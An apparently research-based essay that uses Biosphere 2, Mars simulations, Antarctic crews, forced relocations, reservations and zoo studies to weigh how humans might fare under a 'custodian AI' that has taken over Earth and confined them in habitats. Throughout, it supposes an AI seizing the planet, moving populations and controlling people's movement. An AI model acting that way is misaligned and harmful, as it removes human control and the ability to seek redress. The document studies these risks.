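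| | BIOS-3 | Biosphere 2 | Lunar Palace 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed volume | 315 m³ | about 200,000 m³ | 500 m³ |
| People at one time | 2–3 | 8, later 7 | 4 |
| Longest run | 6 months | 2 years | 370 days |
| Living things put inside | crops and algae | 3,800 species | 35 crops, mealworms, microbes |
| Oxygen | fully recycled | fell to 14.2% | fully recycled |
| Food grown inside | about half | 81%, later all | 73% by dry weight |
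| Overall closure | a little over 90% | – | 98.2% |

*A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an overall closure of 98.2% for Lunar Palace 1, meaning that the system regenerated that share, by weight, of everything the crew needed. The figure makes the system sound more complete than it was, because most of the weight is water. Each person used nearly 19 kilograms of water a day and well under a kilogram of dry food, so the crew could import more than a quarter of their dry food, including most of their meat, and still reach 98.2%. No comparable figure exists for Biosphere 2, but it was better sealed against air loss, leaking less than 10% of its air in a year, while Lunar Palace 1 leaked at a rate of about 15%.

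The remaining 1.8% comes to roughly 130 kilograms per person each year. Over a century that is 13 tonnes, more than a third of the mass that Janhunen's largest dumbbell habitats allow for each resident. This material would pile up as waste, but a custodian AI with energy to spare could burn it and separate the elements for reuse, so incomplete recycling would be only a nuisance for such an AI.

Small systems, however, leave little time for repairs. When the Beijing researchers cut the power for up to four hours, carbon dioxide rose by about 300 ppm an hour. At that rate, it would reach 5,000 ppm, a level that stunts the plants, in about 15 hours. After the researchers restored the power, carbon dioxide took 12 to 24 hours to settle. A change of crew can also upset the balance. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* reports that in an earlier 105-day run, the plants could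 not absorb all the carbon dioxide that three men breathed out, but they kept up with one man and two women.

Recycling air, water and food for a crew appears to be much easier than keeping a varied ecosystem stable. The operators of Lunar Palace 1 could correct an imbalance by changing the soybeans' hours of light or the speed of the waste reactor. The crew of Biosphere 2 could not control thousands of species that ate, shaded and pollinated one another in this way. They pulled up vines by hand, cut the savanna grass because they had no grazing animals, and added chemicals to the ocean to keep it from becoming too acidic.

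A larger enclosure would lose fewer species. Ecologists' rule of thumb, drawn from islands, is that the number of species grows with roughly the fourth root of the area. One Ceres cylinder would have about 9,000 times the floor area of Biosphere 2, which suggests it could keep about ten times as many species. It might keep fewer, because birds, seeds and insects continually arrive on islands, but nothing would arrive in a sealed cylinder unless the AI brought it.

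An AI could also manage each species individually, using robots to pollinate flowers and remove pests, and restock from a reserve population when a species died out. The eight crew members of Biosphere 2, who were hungry and had a farm to run, could not have done this. But the AI would first have to learn what each species needs, which is best done on Earth while the species still live there. If it was in a hurry, it would probably give people only a greenhouse, a few dozen crops and perhaps a park.

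### Crews under observation

By the time the first crew left Biosphere 2, they had split into two groups of four that weren't speaking to each other. They were hungry for much of the two years, and in the Los Angeles Times' *Food Shortage Fed Tension in Biosphere 2*, the botanist Linda Leigh recalls that some of them served uneven portions on purpose to see who would take the biggest. But Leigh says in Gizmodo's *Want to go to space* that the main division was over how to manage the biosphere. Some wanted more research, even if that meant passing things through the airlock, while the others thought keeping it sealed was more important. Managers and scientists outside disagreed about the same thing. Both groups kept working, and Nelson writes that nobody sabotaged the work, because everyone could see that the building was keeping them alive.

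The second crew's mission ended early because of events outside. In April 1994 Ed Bass, the billionaire who had paid for the project, sent in bankers and armed marshals to remove its managers. Three days later two members of the first crew, Abigail Alling and Mark Van Thillo, broke the seals on five doors and smashed some glass panels. They said they feared for the seven people inside, whose air now depended on the new managers. Residents of any sealed habitat would depend permanently on whoever runs its machinery, and could die if the operators neglected it.

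The longest simulation of a spaceflight was Mars-500, in which a crew acted out a return trip to Mars in a building in Moscow. *Temporal dynamics of the gut microbiota in people sharing a confined environment* describes how six men aged 27 to 38 lived in four sealed modules for 520 days, from June 2010 to November 2011. Mathias Basner and colleagues gave the men wrist monitors and found that they moved less and spent more time asleep or resting as the months passed.

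The six men in a 520-day simulated Mars mission reacted very differently to confinement. According to *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars* (Basner et al., 2014), one had symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks. Another had lasting insomnia and often did badly on alertness tests. Two more drifted away from a normal daily sleep rhythm, and the last two had no noticeable problems. The two men with the highest stress and exhaustion reported 85% of the conflicts.

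The Mars-500 crew reported conflicts with mission control about five times as often as with one another. This matters more for spared humans than the sleep records do, because a custodian AI would act as a mission control that nobody had chosen and that was always on duty. Researchers saw something similar at HI-SEAS, a dome 2,500 metres up the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa, where crews of up to six simulated life on Mars for between four months and a year. Goemaere and colleagues (2019) followed the first crew and found that its members were better motivated and less defiant when they felt mission support gave them choices. A sample of six people is weak evidence, but the result agrees with what the Mars-500 crew reported.

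An AI could easily offer some of those choices. Astronauts often name food as one of the most important influences on morale, according to *The Behavioral Biology of Teams*, a review of research on isolated groups. Organisers of a 60-day European simulation concluded that they should suggest menus and never impose them. In Mars-500, different national eating habits and a lack of variety in the food may have caused friction.

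Antarctic stations provide larger samples than simulations do, and their crews are truly isolated, because neither ships nor planes can reach most stations for much of the winter. Palinkas and Suedfeld (2008), in *Psychological effects of polar expeditions*, reviewed decades of research on polar crews and found that poor sleep, low mood, irritability and trouble concentrating are common. About 5% of people develop a diagnosable psychiatric disorder. They also found that many people come back more self-reliant and proud of having coped, and that American navy men who had spent a winter in Antarctica were later hospitalised less often than equally qualified men whom the navy had sent elsewhere.

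Long isolation may physically affect the brain. *Brain Changes in Response to Long Antarctic Expeditions* (Stahn et al., 2019) reports on nine people who spent 14 months at Germany's Neumayer III station. Compared with a group who stayed at home, they lost about 7% of the volume of the dentate gyrus, which helps to form new memories. Their levels of a protein that supports nerve cell growth fell by nearly half, and those whose brains had shrunk most tended to do worse on tests of spatial thinking and attention. The sample was small. A later study of crews at Concordia, in the Antarctic interior, found losses of grey matter that had mostly reversed about five months after the crews left. Nobody knows whether such losses would reverse after 20 years of isolation, or how the brain would change in someone who never left.

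Missile submarines carry around 150 people and stay underwater for two or three months. Navy doctors have found that few of the crew become too mentally ill to work. Navies choose submariners carefully, though, and everyone aboard knows roughly when the boat will surface.

The newest evidence comes from CHAPEA, NASA's series of year-long Mars simulations in Houston. Each crew of four lives for 378 days in a windowless, 3D-printed habitat of 158 square metres. The first crew came out in July 2024 and the second on 31 October 2026. NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (2026) says messages took up to 22 minutes each way, so the second crew could not talk to their families live. For two weeks they had no contact at all, according to Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (2026).

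The results of the second mission so far are mostly the crew's own accounts, which are cheerful. Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, said that on most days she didn't feel isolated, because she had three teammates to rely on. Vesti.bg's *378 дни без слънце и семейство* (2026) reports that James Spicer, the flight engineer, received more than 4,000 emails and was surprised by how little he missed the news. People who have just finished something difficult, with their families watching, are likely to remember it favorably. The crew's health and performance data, which NASA was preparing to process as the mission ended, will be better evidence.

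### Small numbers, crowding, monotony and no exit

These crews faced several hardships at once, only some of which would exist in a habitat for a million people. No study has properly separated the effects of each hardship, but comparing the crews helps.

Most of the quarrels seem to result from the crews' small size. In a crew of eight, everyone has to live with a falling-out between two members, and nobody can find a new friend. Steve Kozlowski, a psychologist who has followed 32 isolation experiments, describes a crew in which one member ate more than their share of the food and wouldn't admit it. The rift was almost beyond repair, according to the Association for Psychological Science. In a town of 10,000, the planned population of the Stanford ring, hardly anyone outside the household would notice the same offence. Large habitats would have crime and politics instead, which isolation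 experiments don't test.

Crowding seems to matter less than one might expect. The Biosphere 2 crew had 40 times as much floor area per person as the CHAPEA crew but got along far worse. This one comparison can't settle the question, because the Biosphere 2 crew were hungry and short of oxygen, and stayed nearly twice as long. Still, it counts against the idea that a custodian AI could keep people content just by giving them more room.

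How monotonous a habitat felt would depend on its design. The Antarctic brain study suggests that monotonous surroundings may be partly to blame for the changes it found, because a dull cage has similar effects on that part of the brain in laboratory animals. But winter crews also lose daylight and most of their social life, and the study could not separate the effects of these conditions. A big habitat could have bright days, strangers and streets that its residents hadn't yet explored. Weather, wild animals and unplanned places would be harder to imitate. Monotony would be worst in a small shelter, and would be of little concern to people left on Earth, even in a large reserve.

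Being unable to leave is the one hardship that every sealed habitat would share, whatever its size, unless the AI let people out. Experiments have barely tested it, because crew members could leave. Jane Poynter, who ran the farm in Biosphere 2, cut off a fingertip in a threshing machine 12 days into the mission, went to hospital, and returned within hours. In SIRIUS-21, an eight-month simulation in Moscow, one of the six crew members left after 33 days because of a health problem that followed a minor arm injury, according to *Retinal vascular changes and arterial stiffness during 8-month isolation and confinement*. The last HI-SEAS mission that NASA funded ended after four days in 2018, when one crew member got an electric shock and another decided to withdraw.

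Antarctic bases show what can happen when people can't leave a shared home. Early in 2025, a member of the nine-person team at South Africa's Sanae IV base sent an email accusing a colleague of assault and asking for help. The government provided counselling by phone and video, and the team stayed together for the winter. A custodian AI could quite easily separate people in such a dispute if it had somewhere else to put them and cared enough to do it.

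### Volunteers and captives

Everyone in these studies had agreed to take part. Interaksyon's *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026) quotes Ellis calling the year "captivity of our own free will." The organisers had picked the crews for good health and steady temperaments, and rejected many others. The Lunar Palace volunteers were all between 24 and 30. Even in a group chosen that carefully, one man in six had symptoms of depression almost every week, so the rate would probably be higher among ordinary people, including those already ill or grieving.

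The crews also knew when they would get out. The Beijing researchers tested the effect of uncertainty by extending the last stay in Lunar Palace 1 by five days, presenting the delay as an accident. The crew coped well, but five days is very little evidence. Some Antarctic researchers have argued that morale sinks just after the midpoint of a mission, whatever its length, as people realise how much is left. Later studies have found this dip in some crews and not in others. If the dip is real, a mission without an end would have no midpoint, and nobody knows whether people would settle down sooner or give up.

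A sense of purpose helped too. Ellis said that contributing to research on human spaceflight kept her going, and the Biosphere 2 crew believed they were taking the first step towards settling Mars. Spared humans would have no such mission unless they found one. The volunteers also had homes, jobs and an intact Earth waiting for them. For all these reasons, permanent captivity would be harder than the experiments suggest, probably much harder.

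In other respects, these experiments make life in a habitat look worse than it would need to be. NASA gave the CHAPEA crews limited supplies, equipment failures and delayed messages to simulate a trip to Mars. A custodian AI would have no reason to ration basic supplies. It could let people bring their families and talk to friends without a delay, and it could provide good food and strong daylight. Those changes would remove many of the crews' complaints. A large, well-supplied habitat might therefore be a more pleasant place to spend a year than any of these facilities, even if its residents minded having to stay much more than the crews did.

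None of the sealed experiments included children. The closest comparison is Esperanza, an Argentine base in Antarctica where families have lived, children have gone to school, and several babies were born from 1978 onwards. Those children could go outdoors and breathe ordinary air, and their families usually went home after about a year.

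## Histories of communities moved or confined

Governments have moved whole towns and peoples, including children and sick people, whom the isolation experiments left out. Many of them never went home. Most of these histories describe loss, but economists have found several displaced groups who ended up richer or better educated than similar people who stayed.

### Displaced people who gained

Early on 23 January 1973, a volcano erupted beside the fishing town on Heimaey, an island off the south coast of Iceland. About 5,300 people left within a day, and lava later covered a third of the houses. When the eruption ended that summer, some families could return to their houses, while others had lost theirs and received compensation from the state. Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson (2022), in *The Gift of Moving*, treated this as a natural experiment because the lava's path was unrelated to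 the residents' talents. Losing a house made people about 15 percentage points more likely to leave the town for good.

Children benefited greatly from leaving Heimaey. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that they gained about $375,000 in lifetime earnings, though with a wide margin of error, and they also stayed in education longer. Their parents ended up slightly worse off. Heimaey was a fairly rich town, so the children did not gain simply by moving somewhere richer. The economists argue that a fishing town suits people who are good at fishing, and that children with other talents did better elsewhere. Their comparison doesn't measure the distress of the evacuation, because the families whose houses survived had fled too.

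Finland had to resettle far more people. It lost territory to the Soviet Union in the Second World War, mostly in the eastern region of Karelia, and moved all 430,000 inhabitants, 11% of Finland's population, to other parts of the country. The government gave farmers new land and assigned each village a particular area so that neighbours could stay together. It paid for about 40% of the property people had lost, covering small losses in full and very large ones by as little as a tenth. *Sex, age, and family structure influence dispersal behaviour after a forced migration* notes that many people had to move several times, and by 1949 only about half of the displaced lived where the government had meant them to.

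*The Long-Term Effects of Forced Migration* (Sarvimäki, Uusitalo and Jäntti, 2010) compared about 2,300 Finns displaced from land ceded to the Soviet Union with 20,600 who had lived west of the new border. By 1971 the displaced men from rural areas earned about 19% more than other rural men. Adjusting for age, occupation and other pre-war differences reduced the gap to 11%, and also adjusting for higher prices where the displaced men then lived reduced it to 7%. Women and townspeople showed no clear gain. As a check, the economists repeated the analysis with an imaginary border 60 kilometres further west, which the Soviet Union had once planned to demand, and found no effect on men's incomes.

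*Habit Formation and the Misallocation of Labor* (Sarvimäki, Uusitalo and Jäntti, 2022) used a larger sample and found that displaced townspeople lost income while displaced rural people gained. A summary by the World Bank and UN refugee agency's Joint Data Center on Forced Displacement puts the gain for male farmers at 16 to 30%. They gained by giving up farming. Displacement raised the share of farmers who left agriculture from 28% to between 40 and 45%. If the additional men who left account for the entire gain, their incomes must have more than doubled on average.

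Oddly, few other farmers left for the same money. Sarvimäki and colleagues considered the quality of the new farms, schooling, social networks and discrimination as explanations, but found no evidence for any of them. They concluded that people become more attached to a place the longer they live there, and will give up a lot of income to stay. Displaced farmers had no such attachment to their new farms, so they went where the pay was best.

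If they are right, the displaced earned more but also suffered a loss that wage statistics don't measure. Sarvimäki and colleagues stress that they measured income, not wellbeing. When the Finnish army retook the territory in 1941, about two thirds of the displaced, including nearly all the farmers, returned to their old homes even though the war was still going on, and they had to leave again in 1944.

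Poland's borders also moved at the end of the war. The Soviet Union took the eastern borderlands, known as Kresy, and more than 2 million Poles had to leave. Most went to newly Polish areas in the west, from which Germans had fled or were being expelled. For *Forced Migration and Human Capital* (2020), Becker, Grosfeld and colleagues added questions about ancestry to a national survey of almost 30,000 people. In 1921, 57.6% of Poles in Kresy were literate, against 63.9% in central Poland. But by 2015, 62.4% of people with ancestors from Kresy had finished secondary school, compared with 47.9% of other Poles.

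Descendants of the expelled Poles average one more year of schooling than other Poles. This advantage appears even among people who live in the same town today and whose ancestors lived within 150 kilometres of the new border, on either side. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Forced Migration Associated with Preference for Education*, the descendants also earn about 10% more than other Poles but own fewer things, even when they can afford them. Becker and colleagues argue that families who had lost farms and furniture came to prefer investing in education because nobody could confiscate it. People who had probably finished school before the expulsion got no more education than other Poles, according to the Joint Data Center's *Forced Migration and Human Capital*, so the benefit went to their children and grandchildren.

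Such good outcomes are unusual. Studies of displacement in Colombia, Bosnia and Rwanda found large economic losses. Dams alone displaced between 40 and 80 million people in half a century. In *The Future of Large Dams* (2005), the anthropologist Thayer Scudder had enough information to judge changes in displaced people's living standards at 44 dams. Living standards fell at 36, recovered at five and improved at three. The people in the Icelandic, Finnish and Polish studies moved within their own country, kept their language and citizenship, and arrived in economies that were growing or about to grow.

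Under a custodian AI, people probably couldn't make those gains in the main ways these communities did. A Karelian farmer could double his income because factories in Finnish cities needed workers. An AI that can run its own industry needs no human workers, and if it also supplies everyone's food and housing, there is little left to earn. People might still value education, but it would no longer get them a better job. The Icelandic result is the most likely to carry over, since a child who is miserable in a quiet farming habitat might thrive in a crowded one, but the AI would have to build varied habitats and let people move between them.

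### Four communities that lost their islands or coasts

In February 1946 an American naval officer asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, to leave temporarily so that the United States could test nuclear weapons there. The navy took them to Rongerik, a smaller atoll, and left them with houses and a few weeks' food. Within two years the islanders were close to starving. The navy moved them to a tent camp and then to Kili, a single island where rough seas prevent fishing for much of the year. Meanwhile the United States exploded 23 nuclear devices at Bikini.

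In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the Bikinians could go home, and over the next decade more than a hundred people moved back. In 1978 the United States had to remove them again, because radioactive caesium from local food was building up in their bodies. A tribunal awarded the community $563 million in 2001, but had money to pay less than 1% of it. The Bikinians' decision to return shows how much they wanted to go home, but they based it on a false official assurance.

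The British government removed 1,500 to 2,000 people from the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, between 1968 and 1973 to make room for an American military base on Diego Garcia. It began by refusing to let islanders return from trips to Mauritius, then let supplies run down, and finally shipped out everyone who was left. Officials had the islanders' dogs killed. The Chagossians had lived modestly on coconut plantations, with housing, rations and gardens. Most arrived in Mauritius or the Seychelles with no home or job waiting, and many ended up in slums. Britain gave Mauritius £650,000 for their resettlement, but the islanders did not receive the money for about five years. Britain later paid another £4 million and expected them to give up their claim to return in exchange.

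The Chagossians have campaigned to return to their islands ever since Britain removed them. In 2000 the High Court in London ruled their exclusion unlawful, and for four years they could legally live on any of the islands except Diego Garcia. Nobody resettled, because there were no houses, jobs or regular ships, and the British government did not provide any. It banned them again in 2004. In a treaty signed in May 2025, Britain agreed to transfer the islands to Mauritius, which would be free to resettle every island except Diego Garcia.

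In 1953 and 1955 the Canadian government moved about 90 Inuit, most of them from Inukjuak in northern Quebec, some 2,000 kilometres north to two places in the High Arctic. It promised them better hunting and said they could come home after two years if they were unhappy. It provided a small store and a police post, but not enough boats, housing or warm bedding. The families had to learn to hunt different animals through months of winter darkness. When they asked to go home, officials put them off or told them to find their own way.

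The government finally paid for people to return in 1989, and about 40 did. Some families were reunited with relatives in Quebec, but parents were separated from their children, because many of the younger generation had grown up in the High Arctic and chose to stay. Canada set up a 10 million dollar compensation fund in 1996 and apologised in 2010. By then, some residents of Resolute and Grise Fiord had never lived anywhere else.

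The people of Tristan da Cunha, an island in the South Atlantic, were treated much better. When a volcano erupted beside their village in October 1961, Britain evacuated all 264 of them to England. It housed them together, eventually in former air force quarters near Southampton, and helped them find jobs. The islanders had electricity, shops and hospitals, and their children went to local schools. They also caught diseases they had little resistance to, and several older people died of chest infections during the first winter.

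In December 1962, after an expedition had found the village mostly undamaged, the islanders voted 148 to 5 to return. Most went back in 1963 to Tristan, which had no airport and was visited by only a few ships a year. About 35 changed their minds and left for England again in 1966, but most of them had returned by the end of 1967.

Tristan is the best evidence that a community may refuse a materially richer life to go home, because Britain had met the islanders' basic needs and let them choose freely. But they were comparing Tristan with a borrowed housing estate in a cold country, not with the best place anyone could have built for them. Some small communities also want to leave. In 1930 the last 36 people on St Kilda, a remote Scottish island group, asked the government to evacuate them. So many young people had already left that those remaining could barely keep their village going.

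### What people lose when they move

Michael Cernea, a sociologist who spent much of his career at the World Bank, studied people displaced by dams, mines and roads. *The Risks and Reconstruction Model for Resettling Displaced Populations* (1997) lists eight ways relocation makes them poorer. Planners can use these as a checklist, since each risk implies a remedy. The examples in the table come from the island and Arctic communities and from a Finnish survey of the late 1940s that Sarvimäki and colleagues cite.

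| Cernea's risk | Example | Could a rich custodian AI prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Landlessness | Bikini has about 6 km² of land, Kili less than 1 | Yes, by providing enough room |
| Joblessness | Chagossians knew plantation work, which was scarce in Mauritius | It could replace the wages more easily than the work |
| Homelessness | Inuit families lived in tents into their first High Arctic winter | Yes |
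| Marginalisation | 40% of local Finns said they would rather marry another local | Partly, since it could avoid putting newcomers among resentful hosts |
| Hunger | Bikinians nearly starved on Rongerik | Yes |
| Illness and death | Chest infections killed older Tristan islanders | Mostly, if it moved people carefully |
| Loss of shared resources | Kili has no lagoon to fish in | Only by keeping or rebuilding an ecosystem |
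| Broken communities | Officials divided Inuit families between two settlements | Mostly, by moving people together |

Hunger and homelessness caused much of the suffering among the people moved from Bikini and the Chagos Islands. The United States could afford to feed 167 people in 1947, and Britain could have built houses in Mauritius. Both governments failed to do so because they cared little about the people they had moved. A custodian AI with abundant energy and robots could also easily prevent hunger and homelessness, but its wealth would help spared humans only if it cared about their quality of life as well as their survival.

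The risk to health depends heavily on how the move happens. *Mortality risk amongst nursing home residents evacuated after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Nomura et al., 2013) covers five nursing homes near the plant. After the 2011 evacuation, residents' death rate rose to 2.7 times its earlier level, but the increase varied greatly between homes, and care during and after the evacuation seems to explain much of the difference. An AI emptying a continent in a month would be carrying out an emergency evacuation on a far larger scale. Moving people more slowly could save many who are frail, but an AI worried about delay would not want to do so.

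Healthier people seem to suffer less lasting physical harm from being moved. Displaced Karelians died at higher rates than the Finnish population overall, but according to *Understanding the Intergenerational Impact of Migration*, the gap disappears when researchers compare them with their former neighbours just across the new border. Eastern Finns generally had poorer health, whichever side of the border their homes were on.

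*Forced Migration and the Childbearing of Women* uses records for the whole population of Finland to show that women whom the authorities moved between the ages of one and 20 later had fewer children than similar women born in the rest of the country. The evidence of an effect on men was weaker. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for later changes in class and location, so women moving to cities does not fully account for it. The effect is surprising because it appeared even among women who were moved when they were far too young to have children, and the paper cannot fully explain it. The early disruption may have made it harder for them to find a partner later.

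People can also lose shared resources without moving. In little more than a decade in the late 19th century, hunters nearly exterminated the North American bison, on which many peoples of the Great Plains depended for food, clothing and trade. According to *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, these peoples had been among the tallest in the world, but that advantage disappeared among those born after the slaughter. Average income in the nations that had relied most on bison is still about 25% lower than in other Native American nations.

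If the AI allowed Earth's ecosystems to collapse, people in reserves could stay on their own land and still lose most of what they did there. Giving hunters or fishers enough food would prevent hunger but not the loss of their occupation, skills or standing. How much that matters varies a great deal between people, and a software engineer in Seoul would probably miss the sea for different reasons than a Bikinian fisherman would.

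### Reservations and permits to leave

For Native Americans, relocation usually ended in confinement. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) uses treaties, court records, maps and tribal archives to compare the lands of several hundred peoples in the contiguous United States before and after dispossession. It estimates that their total land area fell by 98.9%, counting land once for each people that used it, because territories overlapped. If each piece of land is counted only once, the loss is 93.9%.

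About 42% of the peoples in the historical records have no federally or state-recognised land today. Those that still have land hold an average of 2.6% of what they had before. The average forced move was 239 kilometres and the longest was 2,774. Farrell and colleagues had to map the older territories, whose boundaries were often fluid, using whole counties, while they mapped the modern ones using precise census areas. This difference may exaggerate the loss for some peoples, but gaps in the early records understate it, and no plausible correction would make the loss small.

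The new lands were also worse in ways that nobody could have planned. They have more extreme heat and less rain than the old ones, and are less likely to lie above oil or gas. Nearly half of the peoples now face a greater danger of wildfire. Officials chose places that settlers did not want at the time, and the disadvantages grew as the climate and the economy changed. A custodian AI that put people wherever it had least use for the land might repeat this pattern.

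American and Canadian authorities restricted who could leave reservations and reserves. In 1864 the US Army marched thousands of Navajo people about 500 kilometres to Bosque Redondo, a camp in eastern New Mexico, where crops failed and the water made people ill. Around 2,000 died. In 1868 General William Sherman suggested sending the survivors to what is now Oklahoma. Their leaders refused and won a treaty that let them return to part of their territory. The Navajo are now one of the largest Native American nations and have the largest reservation, which suggests that an early return can undo much of the damage.

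From 1885, First Nations people on the Canadian prairies needed a pass from a government agent to leave their reserves, even to visit their children at boarding school. No law authorised this, but agents enforced it in some places for decades. The system cut people off from markets, ceremonies and relatives, and gave one official power over many ordinary decisions. A custodian AI could run such a system perfectly with almost no effort, and people could not evade it with forged passes or the help of sympathetic policemen.

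Even generous confinement can create conflict if it forces separate communities to share a government. *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development* (Dippel 2014) compares reservations that the US government formed from a single band with reservations that combined several bands, which shared a language and culture but had governed themselves separately. The combined reservations are 30% poorer today. The difference persists among reservations of the same tribe, so cultural differences between tribes can't explain it.

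The gap appeared in incomes for 2000 but not 1990. Policy changes in the late 1980s had led to more conflict between the formerly independent bands, about a century after officials put them together. A custodian AI might likewise see no trouble in a mixed habitat for generations while it made all the decisions, then see old divisions reappear once it let the residents govern. It could easily avoid this by letting communities decide whom to live with.

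Rules meant to protect confined people can also limit them. On many reservations, families may not freely sell the land they hold, which has helped keep outsiders from buying it. Dippel and Frye point out that the restriction also makes the land less useful as security for a loan and gives owners less reason to improve it. Spared humans might have little use for loans, but they would face a similar problem if the AI let them live in houses they could not alter, trade or leave to their children.

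The best-known evidence on self-government and health comes from *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), by the Canadian psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde. They examined youth suicides between 1987 and 1992 in nearly 200 First Nations communities in British Columbia. More than half of the communities had none, while a few had rates hundreds of times the national average.

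Chandler and Lalonde looked for six signs that a community controlled its own affairs: a degree of self-government, a legal claim to its traditional land, and local control of schools, health services, police and fire services, and cultural facilities. Communities with none of these had about 138 youth suicides a year per 100,000 young people, while those with all six had no youth suicides. The rate fell fairly steadily as the number of signs increased, and the researchers found a similar pattern in data for the years up to 2000.

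All these communities had been colonised and most were poor, so the contrast suggests that control over daily life protects people even where the larger confinement remains. It isn't proof, because many of the communities were so small that they could easily have had no suicides in six years by chance, and a community that is already doing well is better able to take over a school or win a land claim. Still, local control would require so little of a custodian AI that it would be worth granting on much weaker evidence. It is harder to know whether people would feel in control of a school or council that the AI could overrule at any time.

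### What a rich custodian could not replace

If a custodian AI fed and housed everyone well, kept communities together, moved the sick gently and did what it promised, it would avoid most of what made Bikini, the Chagos removals and Bosque Redondo terrible. The Karelian and Tristan cases come closest to showing what harm would remain, because both governments made a serious effort to look after the people they moved. In both cases, most people went home at the first opportunity, although home was less safe or less comfortable.

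Part of what they missed was the place itself, such as a family farm, a graveyard or a coast where they knew every landing. An AI could copy some of this, but nobody knows whether people would accept the copy. Egypt's Nubians come nearest to having lost a home for good, as people would if an AI dismantled Earth. In 1963 and 1964, before the Aswan High Dam flooded their valley, the Egyptian government moved about 50,000 of them to new villages named after the old ones. From the 1970s, small groups began to settle on the shore of the lake that covered their former homes, and Nubians campaigned until the 2014 constitution promised them a return to the area.

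Attachment to the old home sometimes ends with the generation that moved, but it can also pass to their descendants. The young Inuit who stayed in the High Arctic already had a home there, and the grandchildren of the Poles from Kresy have one where their families resettled. The Soviet government deported about 190,000 Crimean Tatars to Central Asia and the Urals in 1944 and kept them from returning for more than 40 years. When it relented, around a quarter of a million people moved to Crimea within a few years, most of them born in exile. Economic collapse and ethnic violence in Central Asia gave some of them another reason to leave, but they had other places to go and chose Crimea, which many knew only from their parents' stories.

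Whether people stay attached to a lost place may depend on how they lost it. The Tatars had a grievance in addition to their attachment to their homeland, since Stalin had punished all of them for the alleged treason of some. A custodian AI that took the planet for its own use would give spared humans a similar grievance, however comfortable their habitat was. They would also have no way to seek redress, because nobody would have power over the AI. The Chagossians have been able to use British courts, the United Nations and the newspapers, and the Inuit eventually got a royal commission and an apology. These remedies came decades late and often failed, but they existed because other people had some power over the governments responsible.

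People also value being able to go back, whether or not they plan to. In 2015 the British government asked Chagossians about returning to the islands, and 98% of those who replied supported resettlement. Only about a quarter said they would be content to live there under the conditions the government thought realistic. Some of the others may have hoped for better terms, but many apparently wanted a right they did not expect to use. A custodian AI could give people that right after moving them if it kept Earth habitable and let a few of them try returning.

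## Studies of animals in zoos and fenced reserves

Spared humans would be more like captive animals than like the communities that governments moved, because they would have nobody to appeal to. Keepers decide where their animals live, what they eat and whether they breed. The comparison is old. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, told *Omni* magazine that he could imagine people becoming to robots what dogs are to people. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* treats this as a hopeful remark about companionship.

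### Pets, horses and pandas

In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to people who are reassured that horses survived the car. They note that the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. The rest survived because people found them useful or happened to love them. An AI that felt the same way about people might keep only a few, and moving people to a habitat saves the most resources when there are few of them.

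The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a different objection to the comparison with wildlife. People campaign for pandas while the giant earwig dies out unnoticed. Many would also gladly alter the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living animals, so that it caused less pain. An AI with similar feelings about humans might breed people without music or loneliness. It could do that on Earth as easily as in space, so the objection doesn't favour either place. Wildlife conservation does favour Earth in one way, because conservationists generally want animals to live in their own habitat and treat zoos as a backup.

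*Will You Be AI's Pet?* (Jones, 2026), a lecture at Gresham College in London, uses several kinds of pet as models of life with AI. Jones has everyday technology in mind, such as sensors that monitor old people at home, but his models also apply to an AI takeover. A dog gets food, medicine and affection, but loses the ability to provide for itself. A cat gets much the same care but can go outside and ignore its owner. A reptile makes choices within boundaries designed by someone else, and a caged bird is safe in a space far too small for its abilities. Fish live in a wholly engineered environment and stay healthy only while their owner is kind and competent.

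People on an open Earth with a way to leave would live like the cat, and residents of a sealed habitat would be closest to the fish. Jones argues for "re-wilding", which means intervening less and leaving people free to make inefficient choices. His models are metaphors, and only studies of real animals can show how well animals do under a keeper.

### Longer lives

*Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species. The study defined longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals that reached their first birthday had died. By this measure, 84% of the species lived longer in zoos, including every carnivore in the sample. Species that breed early and usually die young in the wild gained the most, because zoos protect them from predators, rivals and disease. Species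 that mature late and have few young gained little, and some lived slightly shorter lives in zoos.

Humans mature late and have few children, and in rich countries most already reach old age, so protection alone would do little to lengthen their lives, though better medicine might do a great deal. But a zoo has to confine a zebra to keep it safe from lions, whereas a custodian AI could bring food, medicine and protection to people in their own homes.

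Elephants are also long-lived, and experts still disagree about how well they do in zoos. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) used records of more than 4,500 elephants, including 786 females in European zoos. African females born in zoos had a median lifespan of 16.9 years. In Kenya's Amboseli National Park, the median was 56 years counting only natural deaths and 35.9 years including deaths caused by people. Asian females born in captivity had a median lifespan of 18.9 years in zoos and 41.7 in Myanmar's timber industry.

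The timber elephants are captives too, but their handlers let them loose in the forest at night to feed and mix with other elephants. Captivity alone therefore can't explain the early deaths in zoos. Moving Asian elephants between zoos lowered their survival for four years. Zoo-born Asian elephants also died younger as adults than those imported from the wild, usually as calves. Clubb and her colleagues trace that difference to gestation or early infancy, so it may be unrelated to how the animals felt about their enclosures. Still, it is a reason not to assume that later generations will do better than the one that arrived.

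Zoos have improved since then. The Zoological Society of London (ZSL, 2026) reported results from a study it led of more than 3,000 zoo elephants. Between 1960–1992 and 1992–2024, life expectancy rose by up to 21% for females and 44% for males. Zoo elephants now survive at least as well as those in Amboseli and Samburu in Kenya and in the Myanmar timber camps.

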